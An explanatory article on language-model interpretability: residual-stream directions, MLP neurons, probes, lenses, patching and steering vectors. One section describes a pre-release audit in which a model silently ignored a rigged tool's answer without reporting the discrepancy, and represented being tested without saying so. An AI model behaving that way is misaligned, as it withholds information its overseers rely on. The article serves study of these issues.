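# Reading and steering language models through residual-stream directions and MLP neurons

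## The residual stream, MLP neurons and two kinds of knowledge

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write a reply, the software running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Almost all current language models are transformers, in which a stack of similar layers repeatedly updates a list of numbers for each token.

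A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The model computes new activations for each input. Anyone who has a model's weights can record its activations as it runs, and can also change them partway through and let the remaining layers continue from the altered values. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, read activations to learn what a model has computed and edit them to steer what it writes.

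Most of this work targets either a direction in the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, or a single neuron in a layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block). These are different kinds of object because of the arithmetic within a single layer.

### One token passing through a layer

The model begins by looking up a vector for the token, its embedding. In Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, this vector has 4,096 entries. It is the first state of the residual stream at that token's position. Let r be the stream as it enters some layer. The layer makes two additions:

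> r′ = r + a

> r″ = r′ + m

Here a is the output of the layer's attention block, which depends on the stream at this position and all earlier ones, and m is the MLP's output, which depends only on r′ at this position. The next layer takes r″ as its input and repeats the two steps. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives the same steps in fuller notation.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own; layers exchange information only through it. In the paper's terms, a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by some of its weights, and "writes" when it adds a vector back. Because layers only add to the stream, whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer adds its negative.

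The final vector is a sum of contributions, but adding a vector early on alters all the contributions that come after it, because every later a and m is a nonlinear function of the stream. The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that the final vector therefore need not shift by the same amount, and the whole model need not be close to linear.

After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary (151,936 in Qwen3-8B). The dot product of the rescaled vector with a token's unembedding vector is that token's logit, or raw score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24%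 and 9%.

Attention is the only part of the layer that brings in information from other positions. Each attention block has several heads that work in parallel, 32 per layer in Qwen3-8B. A head computes a query vector q from the stream at the current position, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ from the stream at every position j up to and including the current one. It takes the dot products q·kⱼ, divides them by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and applies a softmax to get attention weights Aⱼ, which sum to 1. (Despite their name, these are activations, since they change with the input.) The head averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream.

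Elhage and colleagues show that an attention head's work separates into two parts. The queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes and in what form that information arrives. They also show that the usual description of attention, concatenating the heads' results and multiplying them by one large matrix, is equivalent to each head independently adding its own vector to the stream. An experimenter can therefore switch off one head and leave the rest of its layer alone.

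### What a gated MLP neuron computes

An MLP neuron is one hidden unit of the feed-forward block. In most recent models it is a gated neuron, and it has three weight vectors, each with as many entries as the residual stream: a gate vector g, an up vector u and a write vector w. Let x be the stream just before the MLP. The neuron's activation is

> activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and the neuron adds activation × w to the stream. SiLU, which some papers name Swish, is the function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). For large positive z it is close to z, and for large negative z it is close to zero, with a shallow dip to about −0.28 in between. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, describe g and u as the neuron's readers and w as its writer. The MLP's output m is just the sum of what all its neurons write.

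Take a stream with only three entries, x = (1, 0, 2), and a neuron with g = (1, 0, 0), u = (0, 0, 1) and w = (0, 0.5, 0). Then g·x = 1 and u·x = 2. SiLU(1) is 0.73, so the activation is 0.73 × 2 = 1.46, and the neuron adds 1.46 × w = (0, 0.73, 0). The stream becomes (1, 0.73, 2). Changing the signs in x shows what else this neuron can do:

| Stream x | g·x | u·x | Activation | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
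| (1, 0, 2) | 1 | 2 | 1.46 | (0, 0.73, 0) |
| (1, 0, −2) | 1 | −2 | −1.46 | (0, −0.73, 0) |
| (−1, 0, 2) | −1 | 2 | −0.54 | (0, −0.27, 0) |
| (−1, 0, −2) | −1 | −2 | 0.54 | (0, 0.27, 0) |

A gated neuron can therefore add or subtract its write vector, and it can reach a positive activation in two ways. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose write vector closely matches the unembedding vector of the word "again". Based on its weights, they expected mostly positive activations, but 67.7% of its activations combined a positive gate with a negative up value, which lowered the logit of "again". The clearest pattern appeared when both values were negative, about 17% of the time. The largest of those activations fell on words such as "once", where "again" is a plausible next word. A list of the neuron's strongest positive activations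 would have missed this. The sign of an activation also has no meaning apart from the write vector, because flipping the signs of both u and w leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*).

Older models such as GPT-2, which many experiments still use, have simpler neurons. Each neuron has one reading vector k and an activation f(k·x), where f has roughly the same shape as SiLU.

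The example above leaves out normalisation. Before each block, models like Qwen3-8B divide the stream by the root mean square of its entries (and multiply each entry by a learned scale, ignored here). For (1, 0, 2), the root mean square is 1.29, which turns x into (0.77, 0, 1.55) and lowers the activation from 1.46 to 0.82. A large value anywhere in the stream therefore shrinks the input to every neuron in the layer, including those whose reading vectors are zero at that entry.

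The configuration file that Qwen publishes for Qwen3-8B lists 36 layers with 12,288 MLP neurons each, which makes 442,368 neurons. Each has three vectors of 4,096 weights, so the neurons account for about 5.4 billion of the model's roughly eight billion weights. There are 108 neurons for every entry in the residual stream. Their write vectors therefore cannot all be at right angles to one another, and some overlap between what different neurons write is unavoidable. (The hypothesis of superposition, which a later section takes up, starts from a similar shortage of room.)

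### Neurons, residual coordinates and directions

Writers on interpretability use "neuron" and "feature" for several different things. The toy example is enough to separate them.

The 2 in the third place of x is the value of a residual coordinate, one entry of the residual-stream vector. Some papers call these entries residual-stream neurons, but no neuron in the last section's sense computes them. Each is a running total to which every head and every MLP neuron in the model may have added something. The activation 1.46 belongs to an MLP neuron. It never appears in the stream itself, but its effect does, as the 0.73 in the second place. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms in the same way. The paper comes from the interpretability company Goodfire and is central to the recent dispute over whether single neurons are interpretable.

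A direction is a line through the space of possible activations, given by a vector that usually involves many coordinates. For example, d = (0.6, 0, 0.8) has length 1, so the dot product x·d = 2.2 is how far x extends along d. Under Gerstner and Schütze's working definition, a direction is present in a vector when this dot product is well above zero. Experimenters add a steering vector to the stream to move it along a chosen direction. Each neuron reads from the stream along the directions g and u and writes to it along the direction w.

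Each residual coordinate is also a direction, given in three dimensions by a vector such as (0, 0, 1). Qwen3-8B has only 4,096 of these coordinate directions among infinitely many possible directions, which raises the question of whether they are special. A set of axes that is special is called a privileged basis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, take this to mean axes with which the architecture encourages features to align.

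The architecture gives almost no such encouragement for the residual stream. Rotating the toy stream by 45 degrees in the plane of its first and third entries turns (1, 0, 2) into (2.12, 0, 0.71). Rotating the neuron's reading vectors in the same way turns g into (0.71, 0, −0.71) and u into (0.71, 0, 0.71). The dot products are still 1 and 2, so the activation is still 1.46. The same holds for a whole model if one shared rotation is applied to the embeddings, every layer and the unembedding, as *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, explains. The usual normalisation does not prevent this, because rotating a vector leaves its root mean square unchanged.

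The MLP's hidden units cannot be rotated this way, because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately and rotating before it gives a different result from rotating after it. The older activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, provides a simple example. If two neurons have the inputs (2, −2), ReLU gives (2, 0). If the inputs are first rotated 45 degrees clockwise, they become (0, −2.83). ReLU then gives (0, 0), and rotating back cannot recover the lost 2. The axes along which the nonlinearity acts are therefore part of what the network computes. An engineer could renumber the neurons without changing the computation, but could not replace them with mixtures of one another.

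In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that would preserve the model's choice between singular and plural verbs when they fixed all other units at their average values. Sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of MLP output coordinates, although both describe the same block, one just before the write vectors and the other just after. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but each neuron may still lack a single describable meaning.

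Training can, however, make some residual coordinates stand out without the model's computation depending on them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 1,280 residual coordinates and found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of them sometimes took extreme values. Randomly rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its performance, so the finished network did not need those particular axes. When they trained models with rotations built in between the stream and the layers, the models performed as well as the original, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream. They ruled out normalisation and rounding error as causes and suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. *The Loss Does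 Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) supports this suspicion in a matrix-fitting problem. Rotating the coordinates changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, while ordinary gradient descent gave the same answer to within rounding error.

The weights that read the stream give some directions a special role, and the unembedding is the clearest case. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, observes that a component at right angles to every token's unembedding vector has no direct effect on the prediction, though later layers may still use it. In 12-layer models of GPT-2's size, he found that the angle between what attention writes and the model's final logits was between 75 and 96 degrees at every layer. With some 50,000 token vectors in a space of 768 dimensions, hardly any direction can be at right angles to all of them, so a direction's lack of direct effect on the output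 is usually a matter of degree. Still, much of what passes through the stream evidently serves later layers and has little direct effect on the next word.

### Memorised and contextual knowledge

A language model asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in will answer Paris. The question doesn't contain that answer, so it must come from the weights. This is memorised knowledge, or parametric knowledge in much of the literature. If a sentence before the question says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then "Rome" is contextual knowledge, information that the prompt supplies. This disagreement between memorised and contextual knowledge is a knowledge conflict, and the model may answer either Paris or Rome.

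Experimenters need a test for each kind of knowledge. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of code generation, defines a model's parametric knowledge on a query as its answer to the query alone. A conflict arises when added context contradicts that answer. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) breaks facts into triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). The experimenters then write a contextual statement that keeps the subject and relation but changes the object, and check which object the model produces.

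Neither label implies that the information is true. A model may have memorised a mistake that the prompt corrects, or a fact that is now out of date. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the men's football world champions. A model trained before the 2026 final has learned that Argentina are the champions, but it should answer Spain if the prompt reports Spain's victory. Relying on the prompt is a weakness, however, when an attacker has planted false information in it, so no fixed preference for one source would be right in every case.

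Their experiments also show how a conflict test can mislead. If a model reads that the capital of Poland is London and then answers "London", it has overridden its memory only if it had "Warsaw" stored there. So Fouilhé and colleagues first asked 31 models for each fact without a conflicting statement. GPT-2 and the Pythia models (an open family built for research) of up to 2.8 billion parameters could name none of the book authors in the test set, so when they repeated a false author from the prompt, it didn't conflict with anything they could recall. World capitals were a fairer test, since models above about 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of them unaided.

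The association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris is in the weights before the model receives a prompt. The statement about Rome exists only as activations at the positions of the prompt's tokens, and attention heads have to move it to the position where the model produces its answer. There it is added to the residual stream as another vector. After the last layer, Paris and Rome each have a logit, and the logits don't show which answer came from the weights and which from the prompt.

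### Three senses of "carrying" knowledge

Researchers often say that a neuron, a head or a direction "carries" a fact. The phrase can mean at least three things, and different experiments test them.

In the first sense, the unit's weights store the fact. The simplest picture is an MLP neuron whose g and u respond when the stream represents the Eiffel Tower and a question about location, and whose w points towards Paris. The association would be in the weights whether or not the neuron was active. Weights can store only memorised knowledge in this way, because they are set before the model receives the prompt. Real storage is less tidy. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that the same fact depends on different weights in different kinds of task. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that researchers can replace a stored fact by editing layers other than the ones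 where a standard tracing method places it, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the fact was stored.

The second sense concerns transport. When a head copies "Rome" from the prompt to the final position, the vector it writes carries Rome for that run only. The head's weights contain nothing about Rome or the Eiffel Tower and would copy "Oslo" just as well. The usual test for transport is activation patching, copying an activation from one run into another to see whether the answer moves with it. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) distinguish content, the knowledge an answer uses, from routing, which directs later layers to that knowledge. They asked Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct which continent various countries are in. At the end of a question about Kenya, the stream might contain "Africa", or only enough about Kenya for later layers to produce "Africa".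 Wei and colleagues isolated a component that distinguished a question about one country from a question about another, removed the part that represented continents, and reversed what remained. Both the answer and the continent information that formed in later layers changed. Patching such a component would therefore move the answer from one run to another even though the component did not contain the answer.

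In the third sense, the unit's output promotes the answer. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) shows that, if we ignore the final normalisation, a neuron adds to each token's logit its activation times the dot product of its write vector and that token's unembedding vector. The weights fix these dot products, which rank the vocabulary from most promoted to most suppressed, and the activation scales the effect on a given input. If the unembedding vector for "Rome" were (0, 2, 0), the toy neuron would add 0.73 × 2 = 1.46 to Rome's logit, which multiplies Rome's odds against any token whose logit is unchanged by about 4.3. A neuron can promote "Rome" without any connection to the Eiffel Tower, for example by promoting Italian cities, capital cities or capitalised words in general.

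Confusing the third sense with the first can lead to mistakes about which neurons store a fact. An influential method scored neurons by their influence on a correct answer and named the highest-scoring ones "knowledge neurons". *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated the procedure on the last layer of GPT-2 with 20 prompts. Many of the same neurons scored highest for nearly every prompt, whatever the fact, which is hard to reconcile with each fact being stored separately. Setting the 20 highest-scoring neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average, because these neurons promoted common function words such as "the" and the factual signal was stronger without them. In GPT-2, then, the neurons with the most influence on a fact were not the ones that stored it. The original work used BERT, where information flows differently, so this result does not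 settle what the method found there.

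## What can be read from activations, and when the model uses it

A model's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt, so whatever it works out from the text, such as the language of a passage, can exist only as activations. Text the model has already written also carries results forward, but it re-enters the model as embeddings, which are activations too.

Later layers have no other access to the prompt. If an experimenter replaced the streams entering layer 20 at every position with those from another prompt of the same length, the remaining layers would produce exactly what they produce for that other prompt. The architecture therefore guarantees that the activations contain everything the model has inferred, and that a large enough edit can change the output. (The stream at a single position comes with no such guarantee, since information can stay at an earlier position until an attention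 head fetches it.)

Researchers have to test whether a simple calculation can recover a piece of information from the activations, and whether a small change to that part of the activations changes the output in the expected way, because the architecture doesn't guarantee either. For example, a network could store "this passage is in Spanish" in a form so scrambled that only its own later layers can recover it.

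### Linear probes

A linear probe is the simplest way to read an activation. A researcher records the activation x at one layer and position for many prompts, and labels each prompt by whether some property is present. The researcher then fits a vector w and a number b so that w·x + b is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. Finally, the researcher has to test the probe on prompts left out of the fitting, because a probe with thousands of weights and a hundred examples can fit even random labels perfectly.

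A probe can also predict a quantity. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, studied open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their probe predicted the length of the reasoning on maths problems from the activation at the token that opens the reasoning, and its predictions correlated with the actual lengths at more than 0.8. The models may set the length in advance, as the paper suggests, but a probe that had picked up only the difficulty of the problem would also do well, because harder problems get longer reasoning.

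### The logit lens and the J-lens

Unlike a probe, which finds only properties that someone has thought to label, the logit lens needs no labels. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, as if no layers remained, which gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary. This works fairly well in late layers. In earlier layers the top-ranked tokens are often meaningless, because the same content may lie along directions that the unembedding matrix does not match.

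In July 2026 Anthropic published a correction for this problem, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each entry of the final stream changes when an earlier entry changes slightly. For each layer, the researchers computed this table on a thousand prompts, from each position to itself and all later positions, and averaged the results into one matrix J. To read a stream h, they calculate

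> lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J h))

where U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation. If J is replaced by the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the formula becomes the logit lens.

A residual stream with two entries shows how the logit lens and the J-lens differ. Let the unembedding vector be (1, 0) for "the" and (0, 1) for "spider". Suppose a middle layer writes (1, 0) whenever the text implies a spider, and later layers usually turn this into (0, 1). The logit lens would read the middle layer as "the", while the J-lens would first apply the usual later change and give "spider".

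On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens ranked 21, then 42, then 49 highest at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5, although the model wrote only the answer. An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a matrix for each layer but trains it to match the model's final output. Anthropic's researchers found that it tended to miss intermediate results like these and show the final answer instead.

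The J-lens covers only concepts that are single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, on LessWrong, calls the J-lens a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens, but says it finds the variables in a computation while revealing little about how the model computes them. An invited commentary by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda includes an independent replication of some of the paper's findings on an open model.

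### Natural language autoencoders

A ranked list of words still needs interpretation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained language models to describe activations in prose. They used two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor predicts the original activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer to write descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate, while the reconstructor is trained to reduce its reconstruction error.

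Both copies first train on summaries of text written by Claude, since an untrained verbalizer produces nonsense. After training, the pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with zero for always guessing the average activation.

This training does not reward truth or even readability, so the two copies could develop a private code. The researchers tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

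Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it. The auditors therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

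In another case, the auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions indicated that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that result. A separate method that traces influence between internal features supported this account.

The auditors also looked for signs that the model represented its situation as a test even when its text didn't mention one. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. This flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's own text never mentioned a test. The percentages are useful mainly for comparing evaluations with each other. In an evaluation of whether the model would resort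 to blackmail, the method flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model wrote about a test, apparently because 50 tokens were a small sample of a long response.

The descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that are not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several tokens. More fundamentally, the verbalizer is itself a large language model and may infer things that the activation does not contain. The language-switching and calculator cases are convincing because other evidence confirmed them. The method seems best suited to suggesting hypotheses to check against other evidence.

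### Decodable information and used information

Even an accurate reading shows only that information is decodable, meaning that an outside calculation can recover it. The model may not use that information, or may use it only for some purposes.

In the J-lens paper, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish with one of four tasks: name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway through. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings for all four tasks. The researchers then measured how much of the stream lay along the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French", swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the stream unchanged.

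After the swap, the model identified the language as French, and the famous author it gave changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Results were much the same for seven other passages. The model must use the language of a passage to continue it, so it evidently has another representation of the language that the swap did not change. A model can therefore use a direction for some tasks and not for others.

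In a related experiment, most of what the probes picked up had little influence on the model's answer. The researchers built probes for unstated intermediate steps, such as "China" in a question that describes the country without naming it. They split each probe into a part that a few J-lens vectors could rebuild, which held roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping one country for another along the first part changed the answer accordingly in 61% of 90 trials. Swapping along the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-lens values fixed.

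### Ablation and patching as tests of use

To find out whether a model uses a unit, an experimenter has to intervene on it. Zero ablation sets the unit's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. The choice matters when the activation is never close to zero. If a neuron's activation always lies between 4.8 and 5.2, zero ablation removes a large constant contribution that later layers may depend on, so the output may get worse even if the neuron carries no information about the input. Mean ablation keeps that constant contribution and removes only the variation around it.

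Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run of a model with its activation from another run. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give an example. The experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves one component's activation, and substitutes it when running the model on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the saved activation was sufficient to change the answer in this context.

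Ablation tests whether a unit is necessary, patching tests whether its value is sufficient, and the two tests can give different results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two units, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

| Intervention | Output when the input is 1 | Output when the input is 0 |
|---|---|---|
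| None | 1 | 0 |
| Set A to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A from a run with input 1 | 1 | 1 |

Patching shows that either A or B can determine the output, but ablating one alone has no effect, which could lead an experimenter to conclude that neither matters. If the output were 1 only when both units were 1, ablating either unit would break the network, and patching one alone into a run with input 0 would do nothing. Large models contain many backup routes like A and B, so an ablation that has no effect is weak evidence that a unit plays no part.

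### Reading a behaviour and then steering it

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used a probe, a steering vector and ablation to study the same behaviour. He gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 100 requests that conflicted mildly with ordinary values, for instance by calling for the wrong tone. A panel of language models labelled 42 of the replies as asking a clarifying question and most of the others as answering directly.

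The probe read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Its balanced accuracy (50% is chance) was 63% at the first layer and between 83% and 87% from layer 36 to layer 76. To check that the probe was not fitting noise, Jalal-Kamali shuffled the labels 200 times and repeated the whole procedure each time. From layer 16 onwards, the probe fitted to the true labels scored higher than every probe fitted to shuffled labels.

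He also trained a probe on the activations of a much smaller Llama model that had not written any of the replies. This probe reached 72%, presumably because some requests were more ambiguous than others and any competent model would represent that ambiguity. Much of the large model's score may therefore reflect the prompt itself, which leaves about 14 points as evidence of information specific to its coming reply. He notes that even some of that margin may come from the larger model's more detailed representation of the prompt.

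For the steering test, he computed the difference between the two groups' average activations on half the prompts (the next section explains this construction), then added it to the stream at layer 40 while the model answered the other half. The strengths below are relative to the median length of the stream at that layer.

| Steering strength | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
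| Replies that asked for clarification | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

He then removed the direction from the stream at all 80 layers. Clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 when he swapped the roles of the two halves of the data. When he removed a random direction instead, the counts were 19 and 23, although the wording of most replies changed. The direction was therefore sufficient to produce the behaviour and necessary for most of it.

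The study covers one behaviour in one model and used a random direction as a control only for removal. At full strength, the added vector was as long as the residual-stream vector, so adding a random vector of that length would have been a useful comparison. Still, general disruption is unlikely to explain why the rate rose with each increase in strength and fell when the sign was negative.

Sheng and colleagues found the same pattern for the length of reasoning. They subtracted the average activation for easy problems from the averages for harder ones. Adding the resulting vector made the reasoning longer and subtracting it made it shorter, while the length of the final answer stayed about the same. Shorter reasoning was generally less accurate, and adding a moderate amount of the vector raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Because the vector was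 computed from differences in difficulty, the models may use their representation of difficulty to set how long they reason.

### Patches that open an unused pathway

An intervention can change the output in the expected way without acting on anything the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 how this happens when an experimenter patches one direction and leaves the rest of an activation unchanged. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from run A into run B gives

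> patched activation = x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B) v

Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden units (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The output is x, and it comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, while the second is connected but always zero.

If we patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, the activation (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for input 5, even though the patch left the unit that carries the signal unchanged. Along this direction, the runs differ only because of the disconnected unit, and the patch moved half of that unit's difference into the dormant unit.

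This can easily happen with MLP neurons. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per MLP layer but only 768 entries in its residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent combinations of neuron activations cancel out and write nothing. Makelov and colleagues studied sentences that name two people, say that one of them gave something away, and stop where the other's name should follow. They measured how far a patch closed the gap between the logits of the right name and the wrong one. Patching all the neurons in one MLP layer widened the gap by 8%. Patching a single direction among the same neurons, which an optimiser had chosen for its effect, closed the gap by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that writes nothing, the patch closed only 13.5% of the gap. Removing that part should have made no difference, so most of the effect had come from the artificial route.

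A direction in the residual stream did much better under the same kind of check. Patching it reversed the gap, with an effect of 141%, and the check reduced this only to 128%. Editing a fact can also activate a dormant pathway, which may explain why researchers can edit facts in layers that do not seem to store them.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that this definition counts even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. In the original paper, Makelov and colleagues concede part of the point about definitions, because rotating the toy network's hidden units turns the "illusory" direction into the one that carries the signal, which makes the distinction artificial in that network.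 They argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

The dispute matters more for explaining a model than for controlling it, because someone who only wants a different output may not care which route produced it. To learn what the model normally does, researchers should compare patching one direction with patching the whole component, then repeat the one-direction patch without the part of the direction that doesn't affect the component's output.

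### Plausible explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes how standard methods for studying neural networks return plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found regions that seemed to respond. This happened because they had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

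The paper compares a trained model, BERT, with 100 copies whose weights are random. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which words go with which label even though the network has computed nothing about sentiment or grammar.

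The result for geography was more positive. In the small open model Pythia-160m, the embeddings of place names already accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the last trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. The trained layers therefore added something, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

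Interventions can also produce false positives. The paper cites a proof that methods that match a network's activations to a proposed algorithm, and test the match by patching, can in general "find" an algorithm in a random network. One of several objections it discusses is that these are faults of particular methods, which better methods will fix. The paper answers that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's flexibility, are statistical controls that researchers introduced one case at a time. Another objection is that explanations should be judged by their usefulness. The paper replies that a test of usefulness without a random baseline can produce the same false positives.

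By this standard, Jalal-Kamali's shuffled labels rule out a probe that fits noise, but not one that only detects words in the prompt. His smaller Llama model is a better check for word detection, and a Llama-3.3-70B with random weights would have been the most direct one. His steering results are stronger evidence, because word detection alone would not explain why a direction raises and lowers the rate of a behaviour on new prompts.

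## What a steering direction is and why adding one changes the output

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines a steering vector as a direction in activation space that shifts a model's outputs towards a target behaviour when an experimenter scales it and adds it to an activation. A typical example is the vector that Jalal-Kamali added to Llama's residual stream to make the model ask more clarifying questions.

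### Adding, removing and rotating

Let h be the residual stream at one layer and position, v a steering vector, and s the steering strength. The most common operation is addition:

> h′ = h + s v

A negative s pushes the stream the other way. To remove a direction, an experimenter divides v by its length to get a vector d of length 1, then subtracts however much of h lies along it:

> h′ = h − (d·h) d

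Adding a direction makes the same change to every activation, whereas removing it changes each activation by an amount that depends on how much of the direction was already there.

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, proposed rotating the stream instead, which keeps its length the same. Rotation needs another vector e, also of length 1 and at right angles to d. If p is the part of h that lies in the plane of d and e, and |p| is its length, then

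> h′ = h − p + |p| (cos θ d + sin θ e)

This replaces p with a vector of the same length at an angle θ from d. The table shows the result of applying each operation to h = (3, 4), with d = (1, 0) and e = (0, 1).

| Operation | Result | Length | Angle from d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 5 | 53° |
| Add 2d | (5, 4) | 6.4 | 39° |
| Remove d | (0, 4) | 4 | 90° |
| Rotate to 30° | (4.33, 2.5) | 5 | 30° |

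Vu and Nguyen argue that the angle between the residual-stream vector and d matters more than the vector's length, because the vector is normalised before every attention block and MLP. After normalisation, adding d amounts to rotating the vector partway towards d, and removing d amounts to rotating it to exactly 90° from d. A rotation angle also means the same thing at every layer, whereas a strength that works at layer 10 may be too weak at layer 30, where the vector is much longer. Length still has some effect because each block normalises only its own copy of the vector. The lengthened vector stays in the stream, and what later layers add rotates it less.

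### Where steering vectors come from

The simplest way to get a steering vector is to run the model on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one activation from the other. A single pair also differs in ways that have nothing to do with the intended contrast, so most experimenters now average over many examples:

> v = (average h over examples with the behaviour) − (average h over examples without it)

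Taking the difference of means cancels whatever the examples with the behaviour share with the examples without it, along with most quirks of individual prompts. The examples without the behaviour can show its opposite or be arbitrary text. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) tried both in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, and generated the arbitrary text by sampling from the model with an empty prompt.

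The weights of a linear probe can also serve as a steering vector, but they may point in a different direction from the difference of means. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 2 when a behaviour is present and 0 when it is absent, plus some noise, and the second entry is 1 plus the same noise. The difference of means is (2, 0). The best probe's weights point along (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry cancels the noise. The probe detects the behaviour better than the difference of means does, but adding its weights to the stream would also change the second entry, which is unrelated to the behaviour.

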